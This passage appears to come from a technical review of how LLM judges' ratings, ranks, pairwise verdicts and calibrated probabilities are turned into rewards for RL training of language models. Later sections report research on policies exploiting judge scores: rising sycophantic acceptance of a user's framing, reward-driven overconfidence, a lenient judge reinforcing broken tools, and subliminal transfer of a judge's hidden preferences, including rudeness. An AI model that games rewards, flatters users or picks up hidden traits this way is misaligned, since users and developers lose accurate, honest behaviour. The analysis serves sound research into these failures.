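With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, GRPO can't be climbing any objective. If it were, gradually shifting the policy from always earning a 1 to always earning a 2 would raise the objective by some amount c, and shifting it from always earning a 2 to always earning a 3 would raise it by c again. But shifting it directly from 1 to 3 would also raise it by only c, because GRPO ignores the size of the gap. The objective would then need two different values for a policy that always earns a 3.

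ODRPO avoids the contradiction because the direct shift crosses two thresholds and gains 2c. When groups are large, it maximizes the sum of arcsin(√Pₖ) over the thresholds, up to a constant factor, where Pₖ is the policy's chance of reaching level k. Each term is the function that Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived for yes-or-no rewards.

The practical importance of the proof is doubtful. The inconsistency shrinks as groups grow. Dr. GRPO doesn't have it, because without the division the expected update follows the average rating, but the paper doesn't use Dr. GRPO as a baseline. The guarantee also doesn't cover the benchmark runs, which normalized the summed advantages over each batch. This normalization makes the levels depend on each other again, as acknowledged in an appendix. The Gini-median weights have the same effect.

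### Voting over repeated calls

An alternative to using a method that tolerates noise is to collect more ratings from the judge. Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 1, 8, 16 and 32 ratings per answer, using the most common rating as the reward. With MaxRL, the win rate against the untrained policy rose from 0.532 with one call to a peak of 0.546 with 16. With a single call, ODRPO reached 0.569 with Gini weights and 0.572 with Gini-median weights, beating the best voted baseline with a sixteenth as many judge calls. Voting also improved ODRPO, and the Gini-median version reached 0.598 with 32 calls.

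The comparison is weaker evidence against repeated calls than it looks, because plain GRPO with one call also beat every voted MaxRL run, scoring 0.569 in the same setting. MaxRL, which divides by the mean reward, is a weak baseline for 1–10 ratings. It comes from work on pass-or-fail rewards, where the mean reward is the pass rate. On a rating scale, the result of the division depends on where the scale starts. Ratings of 7 and 8 give advantages of ±0.07, while ratings of 1 and 2, also one point apart, give ±0.33.

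The vote is also the wrong average to use, because it reintroduces the rounding error that the mean avoids. If nine of sixteen calls return a 7 and the other seven return an 8, the vote is 7 and the mean is 7.44. Computing this judge's expected rating from its token probabilities would have taken only one call.

A developer could combine the mean with ODRPO, because the method also works on continuous scores. ODRPO sorts the group's scores and multiplies the gap between each pair of neighbours by 1/√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the share of answers above the gap. Each answer's advantage is its position on this stretched scale, shifted so that the group's advantages average zero. The method distorts the original ratings only mildly. In a group of eight, it doubles a gap that splits the answers evenly and roughly triples one that separates a single answer from the rest.

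### Keeping only the ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the gaps altogether. Their method sorts the answers in a group by reward and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst:

Aᵢ = 2 − (rankᵢ − 1) · 4 / (G − 1)

With eight answers, advantages based on rank are always ±2, ±1.43, ±0.86 and ±0.29. Any correction that preserves the order of the scores, including Platt scaling, leaves them unchanged. The argument for using ranks is that developers train reward models on comparisons, so the order of two scores should be more trustworthy than the distance between them.

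The distance between scores can carry information, though. Suppose four answers score 9.0, 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0. GRPO gives them +1.73, −0.54, −0.58 and −0.62, so it reinforces only the first. GOPO gives them +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2. It reinforces the second answer, a poor one, for scoring 0.1 and 0.2 above the last two, and penalizes the last answer as strongly as it rewards the only good one. If the judge's error is about 0.2, the order of the last three is close to random.

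Coarse verdicts can produce ties, which are rare with the scalar reward models in Choi and colleagues' experiments. The formula gives every answer a different rank, so the implementation needs a rule for ties. If it breaks them by the order in which the answers were generated, eight answers all rated 7 receive advantages across the full range from +2 to −2, which produces a strong update based entirely on noise. Giving tied answers their average rank makes every advantage in such a group zero again.

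Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 then compared the GOPO and GRPO policies after the same number of training steps. For the largest model, GOPO won 52–61% of comparisons on summarization and 46–59% on general chat. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half as many steps, and GPT-5 rated its answers at that point about as good as the final GRPO policy's.

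Part of this speed may come from larger steps. The mean squared advantage is 1 in standard GRPO and

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

in GOPO, or 1.71 for a group of eight. GOPO's advantages are therefore about 31% larger at the same learning rate. Choi and colleagues themselves connect the larger gradients to faster drift from the reference model. A GRPO run with a correspondingly higher learning rate would help to separate the effect of ranking from that of step size.

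### Rewarding the best of a bad group

Finer verdicts can also reinforce answers that the judge rated as failures, which pass-or-fail verdicts don't do. Suppose a judge rates four answers 2, 2, 3 and 5, and an answer needs a 6 to count as correct. A pass-or-fail judge would fail all four, and the policy would learn nothing from them. With ratings, the average is 3, so the answer rated 5 gets a positive advantage and the update makes that wrong answer more likely. Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, found that 18% of the answers in an early training batch of 512 were failures with positive advantages.

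Their remedy, CoRPO, puts a floor under the baseline:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − max(pass mark, mean(r))

The four answers now get −4, −4, −3 and −1. Once the group's average rises above the pass mark, the method subtracts the average as usual, so answers that pass but score below the average get a negative advantage. A failed answer can never get a positive advantage.

It is debatable whether this corrects an error. Moving probability from answers rated 2 to answers rated 5 raises the average rating. A baseline that is the same for every answer also cancels out of the average update, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1 and can't all fall together. Without division by the standard deviation, CoRPO's average update on a prompt therefore points in almost exactly the same direction as GRPO's. The individual updates differ because CoRPO pushes down every failure it has sampled, which moves probability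 towards answers it hasn't sampled yet. That could help a policy that keeps producing near misses, but it also makes the updates noisier.

The floor also makes the judge's overall leniency matter, which it doesn't when answers are only compared within a group. If a lenient judge rates wrong answers 7, those answers pass a floor of 6.

Garg and Venkatesh tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B to judge code. The model rates two programs at a time, each from 0 to 10, and its reward comes from known labels, not from another judge. In the tests, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is right. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and test-set sizes.

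| Test | Problems | GRPO | Baseline fixed at the pass mark | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, one program correct | 196 | 170 | 166 | 166 |
| Code, both correct or both wrong | 98 | 68 | 77 | 74 |
| Mathematics, one answer correct | 157 | 126 | 131 | 128 |

GRPO did slightly better on the first test, the only one that resembles the main training data. The alternatives led on the other two, but CoRPO's advantage was eight problems out of 255. The fixed baseline did at least as well as CoRPO on all three tests, although it lacks CoRPO's distinguishing feature, the switch to relative comparison.

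### Breaking ties in rubric scores

A rubric score can tie two answers that satisfied different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, break such ties with a model from educational testing, where some exam questions reveal more about a student than others. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and an answer of quality z satisfies it with probability

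P(satisfied) = Φ(a · (z − b))

The reward is the value of z that best fits all of an answer's verdicts, with slight shrinkage towards zero. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and continues to train on the judge's verdicts as the policy changes.

For example, two criteria might have equal weights and a discrimination of 1, with one of average difficulty (b = 0) and the other hard (b = 2). An answer that meets only one of them scores 0.5 under the rubric, whichever one it meets. Under the model, with a standard normal prior pulling scores towards zero, the answer scores 0.43 if it meets only the average criterion and 0.62 if it meets only the hard one. The preference reverses if the difficulties are −2 and 0, when meeting only the easier criterion gives −0.43 and meeting only the harder one gives −0.62. Surprising verdicts count for more, so an answer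 gains a lot by meeting a criterion that almost no answers meet and loses a lot by failing one that almost all answers meet.

This rule is reasonable, but it depends on the shape of the curve, so a modelling choice unrelated to the answers can determine which of two gets reinforced. If the logistic function replaces Φ, answers that meet the same number of equally discriminating criteria always tie. With discriminations fixed at 1, Φ separated 83.3% of the pairs with equal counts on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a scientific one, while the logistic function separated none.

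Across 12 combinations of dataset and policy, the method reduced tied pairs by 2% to 58%. In groups of eight, the tie rate fell from 5.8% to 3.6% on the medical data and from 20.6% to 19.1% on the scientific data. No rule of this kind can separate answers that received identical verdicts on every criterion, and such pairs probably account for most of the remaining ties.

The new distinctions are fairly repeatable. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same answers three times. The share of answer pairs that received different scores and kept their order between calls rose from 54.1% to 59.5%, averaged over three datasets. That version of the method estimated each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from 48 stored answers per prompt, which gives it more information than a text-based prediction has.

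In training, the method raised the average share of criteria satisfied by 1.7 points over ordinary rubric scores for Qwen3.5-4B. It made practically no difference for Qwen3.5-2B (−0.2) or Llama-3.1-8B (+0.1). Each figure comes from one training run.

RaR-Science had by far the most ties in the repeatability test (60.2% of pairs under ordinary scoring and 46.8% under the new method), but training with a frozen version of the network improved its score by only 0.1 points. The same training improved the medical score by 2.4 points, although only 2.5% and 1.7% of the medical pairs were tied. If the method helps, it may work mainly by changing the spacing between answers that were never tied. Like the experiments on critique order, this result is evidence against using the tie rate to predict how much a policy will learn.

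Knowing how informative each criterion is can also save judging time. The method selected the most informative criteria as it went along, judged only half of the full set, and stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric.

*Within-group remapping* addresses near-ties instead. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, noticed that answers with one transcription error and answers with ten could both score above 0.9 on the same criterion. Before adding up the criteria, they stretch each one's scores across the group:

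new score = ℓ + (u − ℓ) · (s − min) / (max − min)

The bounds depend on a threshold. If every answer in the group reaches it, the lower bound ℓ is 0.5, and otherwise it is 0. If any answer exceeds it, the upper bound u is 1, and otherwise it is 0.5. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.78 and 1. The bounds prevent the best answer in a group of failures from being rescaled to 1.

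Equal scores stay equal under this formula, so it can't break an exact tie. With a single criterion, it doesn't change standard GRPO's advantages either, because linear rescaling doesn't affect them. It matters only when a rubric has several criteria, where it gives a nearly saturated criterion more influence on the total.

The remapping can even create ties when combined with the paper's next step, which sets the whole reward to zero if an answer gets only partial credit on two essential criteria. Suppose the three answers above have the same scores on a second essential criterion. After remapping, the first two have partial credit on both criteria, so both get zero, although their raw scores differed and were at least 0.90.

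Yu and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with the full method and, for comparison, with final-answer checks alone. The full method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. It also adds rubrics, separate checks for individual criteria and a specially trained judge, so these gains can't be credited to remapping.

### From comparisons to scores

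Pairwise verdicts need more processing, because "A is better" isn't a score. The simplest conversion is to compare every answer with every other answer in the group and use the share of comparisons that it wins:

score = wins / (G − 1)

Eight answers form 8 · 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. Judging each pair in both orders to offset position bias takes 56 calls, while rating each answer separately takes eight. For 16 answers, comparing all 120 pairs in both orders takes 240 calls, and rating each answer takes 16.

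If the judge gives one verdict per pair and can't declare ties, each of the eight answers wins between 0 and 7 comparisons, so there are eight possible scores. Judging each pair in both orders, or counting ties as half a win, gives 15. This is no finer than a modest rating scale, but the judge can't bunch all the answers at one end of it because the total number of wins in the group is fixed.

If the judge is perfectly consistent, the win counts are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages run in equal steps from +1.53 to −1.53, regardless of how much the answers differ in quality. A tournament thus produces the same evenly spaced ranks as GOPO and has the same weakness. If the judge must always pick a winner, even eight equally good answers produce a full-strength update.

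Inconsistent verdicts bring ties back. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three beat the other five answers, then all three tie for the top score with six wins each. No single number per answer can represent such a cycle. A tie is arguably the right outcome, since the verdicts give no reason to prefer one of the three.

The judge's probability for the "A" token can rank answers whose pairwise verdicts form a cycle. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.55. Averaging each answer's win probability over its two opponents gives 0.675 for A, 0.475 for C and 0.35 for B. The 0.9 puts A first and B last, which helps only if the judge's high confidence in that comparison was justified.

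GRAM, the method of Wang and colleagues, compares every answer with the same reference, which avoids both cycles and quadratic growth in judge calls. Eight answers need 16 calls when each comparison is run in both orders. All the resolution comes from the token probability, because a single verdict in each order would leave only three possible scores (0, 0.5 and 1). The scores also depend heavily on the choice of reference. If the policy becomes much better than the reference, every answer will win with a probability close to 1, much as a fixed pass mark stops dividing a group once the policy improves.

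GRAM's training counteracts extreme probabilities with *label smoothing*, which treats each human preference as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing factor ε, the training loss is lowest when the judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 1 − ε (0.9 if ε is 0.1) rather than 1. The paper shows that this loss is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the gap between the two answers' scores. Smoothing keeps the rewards graded but makes the judge underconfident on pairs where everyone would agree.

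### A self-judged tournament

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, ran the full tournament of 56 calls per prompt. They trained a small Gemma-4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The policy was its own judge, so the judge changed during training. One pass through the 780 prompts required 43,680 judgements, compared with 6,240 for separate ratings.

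If the judge prefers a different answer after a swap of the order, the method records a tie. The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, so the researchers used the *Rao-Kupper* model, which adds a parameter ν greater than 1:

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν · e^(sⱼ))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two answers' strengths, and the probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting both win probabilities from 1. With ν = 1.5, two equally strong answers each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. If one answer's strength is higher by 1, it wins 64% of the time, loses 20% and ties 16%. The algorithm fits the strengths to the 28 results and pulls them towards a neutral value, because an undefeated answer's strength would otherwise grow without limit.

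An answer's reward is its strength minus a penalty for being longer than the rest of the group. The method computes advantages with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so evenly matched answers produce small updates. This avoids the main drawback of plain win counts with forced choices.

Position bias made these ties common. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, the untrained judge failed to pick the same winner in both orders 33.5% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a much larger Gemma model. When the small judge did pick a consistent winner, it agreed with people 78.5% of the time, nearly as often as the larger one (80.4%). Because each pair was judged in both orders, much of the small judge's weakness led to ties rather than wrong rewards.

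Training made the judge less decisive. Afterwards it left 47.3% of the pairs unresolved, though its accuracy barely changed on the pairs it resolved both before and after training. A tournament judge that shares the policy's parameters can therefore lose resolution during the run, even though the tournament format stays the same.

The policy learned to write the firmer prose that the judge rewarded, with more "must" and "should". Its verdicts on difficult moral choices became more stable, changing with the order of the options in 6.6% of cases instead of 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's questionable framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.

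These results can't show whether comparisons make better rewards than ratings, because both of the paper's control experiments kept the tournament. One changed the source of the dilemmas, and the other changed the treatment of the policy's private reasoning. Landesberg's audit is also mixed, since direct comparison removed nearly all the ties but didn't reliably improve the choice among four answers. A fair test would train the same policy with the same judge in both formats and allow each format the same number of judging tokens. Rating takes fewer calls, so the remaining tokens could go to repeated ratings, which would be averaged to reduce noise.

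## Training with calibrated probabilities while the policy changes

A judge that is well calibrated on one set of answers can be badly calibrated on the answers the policy writes a hundred training steps later. Tests on fixed answers can't show whether this happens. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured a judge's calibration on the policy's own answers throughout training, and compared the trained policy with several controls.

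### A calibrated judge and its controls

Their method, RLCDR (reinforcement learning from calibrated decision rewards), uses a judge called FxAI-DM, which the authors' own company, FuturixAI, built from Qwen3.8-27B. The judge writes no text. It reads a mathematics problem and an answer, and an added output head puts probabilities on two options: the final answer is correct, or it isn't. It never sees the reference answer. The reward calculation has three steps:

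1. Ask the question with the options in both orders, and average the two probabilities of "correct".
2. Convert the average to log-odds z and apply Platt scaling: r = σ(1.036 · z − 0.556).
3. Use r as the reward and subtract the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

The two numbers in step 2 come from 1,024 labelled answers to MATH problems, which four other models had written. They stayed fixed during training. (The paper's headline figure of about a hundred labels comes from its offline tests.)

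The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on MATH problems, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem. In one control run, a coin flip set each reward, because earlier experiments had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. A second took its rewards from the answer key. A third used Qwen3.8-27B itself as the judge, with the same prompt and both option orders, and read the token probabilities of the option letters. That judge had its own Platt fit to the same 1,024 labels. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems, with four attempts at each.

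| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 863 |
| Token probabilities | 75.5% | 856 |
| RLCDR | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

RLCDR beat the random reward by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval of 2.05 to 6.05, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gain. It also matched the answer key to within about 1.6 points, which is a strong result for a reward that uses no reference answers.

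### Better calibration, similar policies

During training, RLCDR's judge was clearly better than the token-probability judge. The figures below cover 25,600 answers for each judge, taken from the run that used that judge.

| Measured on the policy's answers | Token probabilities | RLCDR |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.141 | 0.074 |
| Brier score | 0.106 | 0.077 |
| AUROC | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| Ranked the only correct answer in a group first | 52.3% | 59.3% |

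Yet halving the calibration error did not significantly improve the policy. The difference on MATH500 was 1.3 points (interval −0.5 to 3.1, p = 0.16). Halfway through training, the token-probability run was ahead, 74.8% to 73.9%, but a second evaluation of the same RLCDR checkpoint gave 74.85%.

Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong. In those groups, a judge cannot rank correct answers above wrong ones. The judges still gave the answers slightly different scores, for reasons unrelated to correctness. These differences stayed small because they were not divided by the standard deviation.

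Much of the difference in ECE also came from how far below the true accuracy each judge scored on average. RLCDR's average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout training, and the token-probability judge's was 0.09 to 0.13 below. ECE can't be smaller than this gap, and the gap accounted for most of each judge's ECE. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each group of answers, which cancelled whatever part of the error the answers in a group shared.

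The experiment doesn't isolate calibration either, since both judges had a Platt fit. It lacks a run that uses RLCDR's judge without the fit. That run might have trained almost the same policy, because the fit changes this judge's probabilities little. Raw probabilities of 0.97 and 0.10 become 0.95 and 0.06, which widens the gap between them only from 0.87 to 0.90. For the token-probability judge, the same two values become 0.85 and 0.09.

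One of the paper's own tests suggests that the judges differ in more than the readout, which the paper describes as their only difference. When the researchers trained new output heads on both models' internal activations with the same labels, the original Qwen model still did worse, with a Brier score of 0.198 on PPE against 0.177 for FuturixAI's model. FuturixAI's training had evidently changed what the network computes before the output head, so a better readout on an unchanged Qwen model might gain less than the difference between the two judges.

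These results are from one training run per reward, one small policy and one subject. The intervals come from resampling test problems, so they leave out variation between training runs. The judge is also about 15 times the size of the policy, so some of the benefit may come from a strong model teaching a weak one.

### When most answers are wrong

Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated the training on the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved at most three times in eight attempts. Groups with no correct answer are common here, and an answer key gives them no update. The researchers therefore asked the judge a second question: which step of the answer contains the first error? From its probabilities q they computed the expected share of the answer that comes before the error:

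progress = q(no error) + Σ q(step k) · (k − 1)/n

For a five-step answer, if the judge assigns probability 0.8 to an error in step 4 and 0.2 to no error, the progress score is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.68. The reward without an answer key was r + (1 − r) · 0.5 · progress, where r is the calibrated probability that the final answer is correct. A third run combined the answer key with the progress score, giving correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers half their progress score.

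| Reward (50 steps on hard problems) | MATH500 | Hardest level of MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Judge only | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Answer key plus judge's partial credit | 75.7% | 52.1% |

The differences between the trained policies aren't significant, but the judge-only run also learned more slowly on its training problems. The judge had become overconfident, giving answers an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were.

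A change in the base rate could explain both this error and the earlier, opposite one. Of the mathematics answers used for the Platt fit, 36% were correct. The policy did better than that on the full training set, since about four groups in ten must have been entirely correct, and the fixed curve gave rewards that were too low. The policy did worse on the hard problems, and the same curve gave rewards that were too high. A policy that improves during a long run would also raise the base rate.

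The proposed remedy is to refit the curve on about a hundred labelled hard answers. This should correct the average level, but it might not help the policy. Adjusting for the change in base rate means lowering the log-odds by about 1, which turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.36 and 0.08 and shrinks the gap between the two answers from 0.40 to 0.28.

The judge's weaker discrimination on these problems may matter more. Its AUROC fell to 0.89, and it gave 35% of the correct answers a probability below 0.5. With partial credit included, correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a difference of 0.32, compared with 1 when the answer key is used.

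The partial credit reflected real errors. For 800 failed answers, the researchers had the untrained policy finish the solution from just before the step the judge flagged, and again from just after it. The success rate fell from 13.3% to 6.9% when the flagged step was included, while including a randomly chosen step made no difference.

### The comparison with a scalar reward model

No training run used a scalar reward model, so the comparison with one is offline only. That model was Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 26 million preference pairs. Each method used 100 labels for calibration. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

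| Benchmark | Token probabilities | RLCDR's judge | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (single answers) | 0.222 | 0.184 | 0.217 |
| JudgeBench | 0.373 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| RM-Bench | 0.219 | 0.160 | 0.079 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.215 | 0.214 | 0.153 |

The scalar model scored much higher on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which test the task it was trained for, choosing better answers over worse ones. It also scored higher on the code and GPQA science questions in PPE.

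RLCDR's largest advantage was in judging single answers on PPE, where its AUROC was 0.809 against 0.708 for the scalar model. That test compares answers to different problems, which adds error for the scalar model because the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary for each problem. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so the scalar model wouldn't have this disadvantage there. The offline results therefore don't predict which of the two would train the better policy.

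The calibration curve fitted on mathematics lowered the ECE of RLCDR's judge on all four other subjects but raised the ECE of token probabilities on each of them. Code remained a problem. Only 74% of the programs that RLCDR's judge scored above 0.9 before calibration were correct. A model that reads a program without running it can easily miss the case that fails a hidden test. Refitting the curve on 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

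### Adding a judge's score to a verifier's

In the hard-problem run that combined the answer key with partial credit, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.5, so it never outscored a correct one. But partial credit can still reinforce a bad answer when every answer in a group is wrong.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. The policy writes small tools, each a Python function with a description that other models use to call it. In an early version of the system, a verifier gave a tool zero if its description named a function that didn't exist in the code, but the judge only halved its score for the same fault. The judge's score had a weight of 0.5 in the total, so a broken tool with a halved score of 0.4 would earn 0.2.

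If the other seven tools in the group earn zero reward, the group's mean is 0.025 and standard GRPO gives the broken tool an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven failures. If one of the seven works and earns 1.9, the mean rises to 0.26 and the broken tool's advantage becomes slightly negative. The judge's leniency therefore matters mainly in groups where almost every tool fails.

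The training run deteriorated. The share of tools with a missing function fell from 23.4% to zero over the first five steps, then jumped to 13.5% and 14.1% in the next two. Tam and colleagues blame the judge's partial credit, but they also state that training stopped such tools before the judge scored them, so the tools would have earned no credit from it. The paper's indirect explanation is more plausible. It holds that the judge had favoured code split into several functions, and as the policy wrote more code this way, the names in the description increasingly failed to match those in the code. The evidence comes from one run and was reconstructed afterwards.

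They fix this by setting the judge's score to zero whenever the verifier's is zero, and by stating the verifier's rules in the judge's prompt. Removing the judge altogether lowered accuracy on unseen tasks from 78.3% to 67.8% in the final system, which treats the judge's score as a separate reward.

### A lookup table from ratings to success rates

When a judge's rating is added to a final-answer reward, the spacing between ratings also affects the total. If steps are rated from 0 to 3, each one-point increase adds the same amount, although the increase from 2 to 3 may make little difference to the outcome. Jiang and Ferraro (2026) correct this in *SCRIBE* with a lookup table. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, rates each stage of a solution against a rubric for that kind of stage. For each kind, they measure how often the whole task succeeds after each rating and adjust the rewards to match those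 success rates.

Suppose tasks succeed 10%, 35%, 78% and 80% of the time after ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With these rates as rewards, moving from a rating of 1 to 2 raises the reward by 0.43, while moving from 2 to 3 raises it by only 0.02. This mapping reduces the four-level scale to nearly three levels, which is appropriate if the top two ratings predict the same outcome.

However, success rates depend on the policy as well as on the quality of the stage. A policy that learns to recover from small slips will succeed more often after a rating of 2, so the table will be out of date. Jiang and Ferraro re-rated 20 fixed stages per task type five times during training and found that only two stages changed rating. This shows that the judge rated old answers consistently, but it doesn't test whether the success rates still held for new ones.

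Their published comparison varies the weight of the judge's reward, with the final-answer reward making up the rest, and leaves the table in place throughout.

| Weight of the judge's reward | MATH500 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 51.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.8% | 63.3% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 51.7% |
| 0.7 | 82.7% | 33.4% |

The untrained policy scored 89.1% and 43.3%, so giving the judge most of the weight made the policy worse than no training. The exact best weight is less certain because AIME25 has only 30 problems, and the lead at 0.3 amounts to three or four of them.

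### Does the policy become overconfident?

A reward can also distort the confidence that a policy expresses in its answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that the reward models used for PPO favoured answers that stated high confidence, whatever their quality, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback made policies overstate their confidence. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, wouldn't remove this bias, because confident and hesitant answers in the same group receive different bonuses. Platt scaling wouldn't either, because it keeps the answers in the same order. The paper's two remedies are to include stated confidence in the reward model's training data and to adjust each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error and kept performance comparable to ordinary PPO.

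A policy can become overconfident even with a perfect grader. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is inherent in rewarding whole answers as right or wrong. Suppose that on some type of problem one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, and the policy can't tell the cases apart. If it gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first, it is right 60% of the time, so training pushes the probability of that answer towards 1. An overconfident policy is therefore weak evidence that its judge was miscalibrated.

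*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that a reward for correctness alone ignores the policy's stated confidence, and so has no built-in bias toward higher or lower values. Developers who want honest confidence values have to reward them, and the choice of formula matters. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests adding a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the policy's confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). This would make calibration worse. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.42 for a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a confidence of 1.

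Even a proper scoring rule can be lopsided. One reward in the study of reward functions, Overconfidence-k, gives a stated confidence c an expected reward proportional to

(pk + 1) · ln(ck + 1) − ck

where p is the true chance of being right. The derivative with respect to c is zero at c = p, so honesty earns the most. But with k = 10 and p = 0.5, stating 0.7 costs only about 63% as much as stating 0.3. A policy that can't estimate p exactly would do better to err upwards.

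Like judges, policies tend to state only a few confidence values. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a calibration reward lowered a policy's ECE without improving its AUROC. The policy moved probability among a few high values until its average confidence matched its average accuracy, but it didn't learn to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy samples. If the policy states low confidence for 1% of its answers, fewer than 8% of groups of eight will contain such an answer.

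### What small score differences can carry

Continuous scores let the policy learn from differences between responses that a coarse verdict would hide, and some of those differences are unrelated to quality. None of these studies directly tests whether policies exploit them. RLCDR showed no sign of such exploitation. Its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and on hard problems the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10%. But the runs lasted at most 100 steps and omitted division by the standard deviation, which would have magnified small differences within an all-correct group.

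Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that tiny differences in scores can pass a judge's unrelated preferences to the policy. A small policy, Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been prompted or fine-tuned to love a particular animal, such as the elephant. The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list, a far finer score than a written rating. After 80 steps of standard GRPO, the researchers measured how likely the policy was to name that animal as its favourite, compared with a policy that started from the same parameters but trained with a judge that preferred a different animal.

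Of the experiment's 48 versions, two were excluded because the policy wrote too few valid lists. The preference passed to the policy in 17 of the remaining 46, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The effects were small, with the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differing by about 7% on average between the paired policies. The policies' answers when asked to choose an animal changed in only two of the 12 versions tested this way, and neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests.

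The cause of the transfer is clearer than its practical importance. Kim and Choi had both judges score every list, then split the scores into a shared part and a differing part. The differing part made up only a few per cent of the variance. In the two versions where they trained on the shared part alone, the policies still changed about as much overall, but the preference no longer transferred.

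Replacing the scores with ranks did not detectably weaken the transfer in the same two versions, so keeping only the order does not reliably protect against it. Coarse ratings might block more of the transfer by giving the same rating to lists whose scores barely differ, but nobody has tested this. The effect would probably depend on how the judge produces the rating, since sampling preserves small differences on average, while greedy decoding usually rounds them away.

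Kim and Choi found that less innocent traits could also transfer through the same channel. When judges were told to value rude, harsh or persuasive answers, a transfer appeared at one or more points during training in seven of 12 settings. At the end of training, a transfer was present in six settings, and in two of those it went against the judge's preference. The policy's choices between descriptions of its own manner shifted by at most one percentage point.

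Using a different model as the judge may be the simplest precaution. None of the 46 versions met the criterion for transfer with judges from the other model family, and neither did any of 16 combinations with larger judges from either family. Those judges' scores also reflected the preference, but they scored different lists higher, and rewarding those lists didn't move the policy towards the animal.

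## What developers report about the judges they train with

Most of the training runs described so far were experiments on policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Companies that train much larger models describe their judges in technical reports. These reports are good evidence that a developer adopted a method and got a working model from it, but weak evidence that the method caused the result. This is because a new release usually changes the data, the architecture and the training algorithm along with the judge, and nobody retrains a model of that size just to compare two readouts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as production systems that use rubric-like criteria, and notes that developers often document these practices only in part.

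### Soft labels and clamping

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) is an early account of using a judge's token probabilities in training. Anthropic wanted to make a model less harmful without collecting human labels for harmlessness. The researchers gave the judge a prompt, two answers and one of 16 written principles, picked at random, and asked which answer was less harmful. They rescaled the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" to add up to 1 and used them as *soft labels*. If A had a probability of 0.7, its label was 0.7 instead of 1.

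These labels were used to train a scalar reward model, whose scores then served as the policy's rewards. In this setup, coarse labels don't create ties among the policy's answers, because the reward model outputs a real number however coarse its training labels are. The labels do affect how far apart its scores are.

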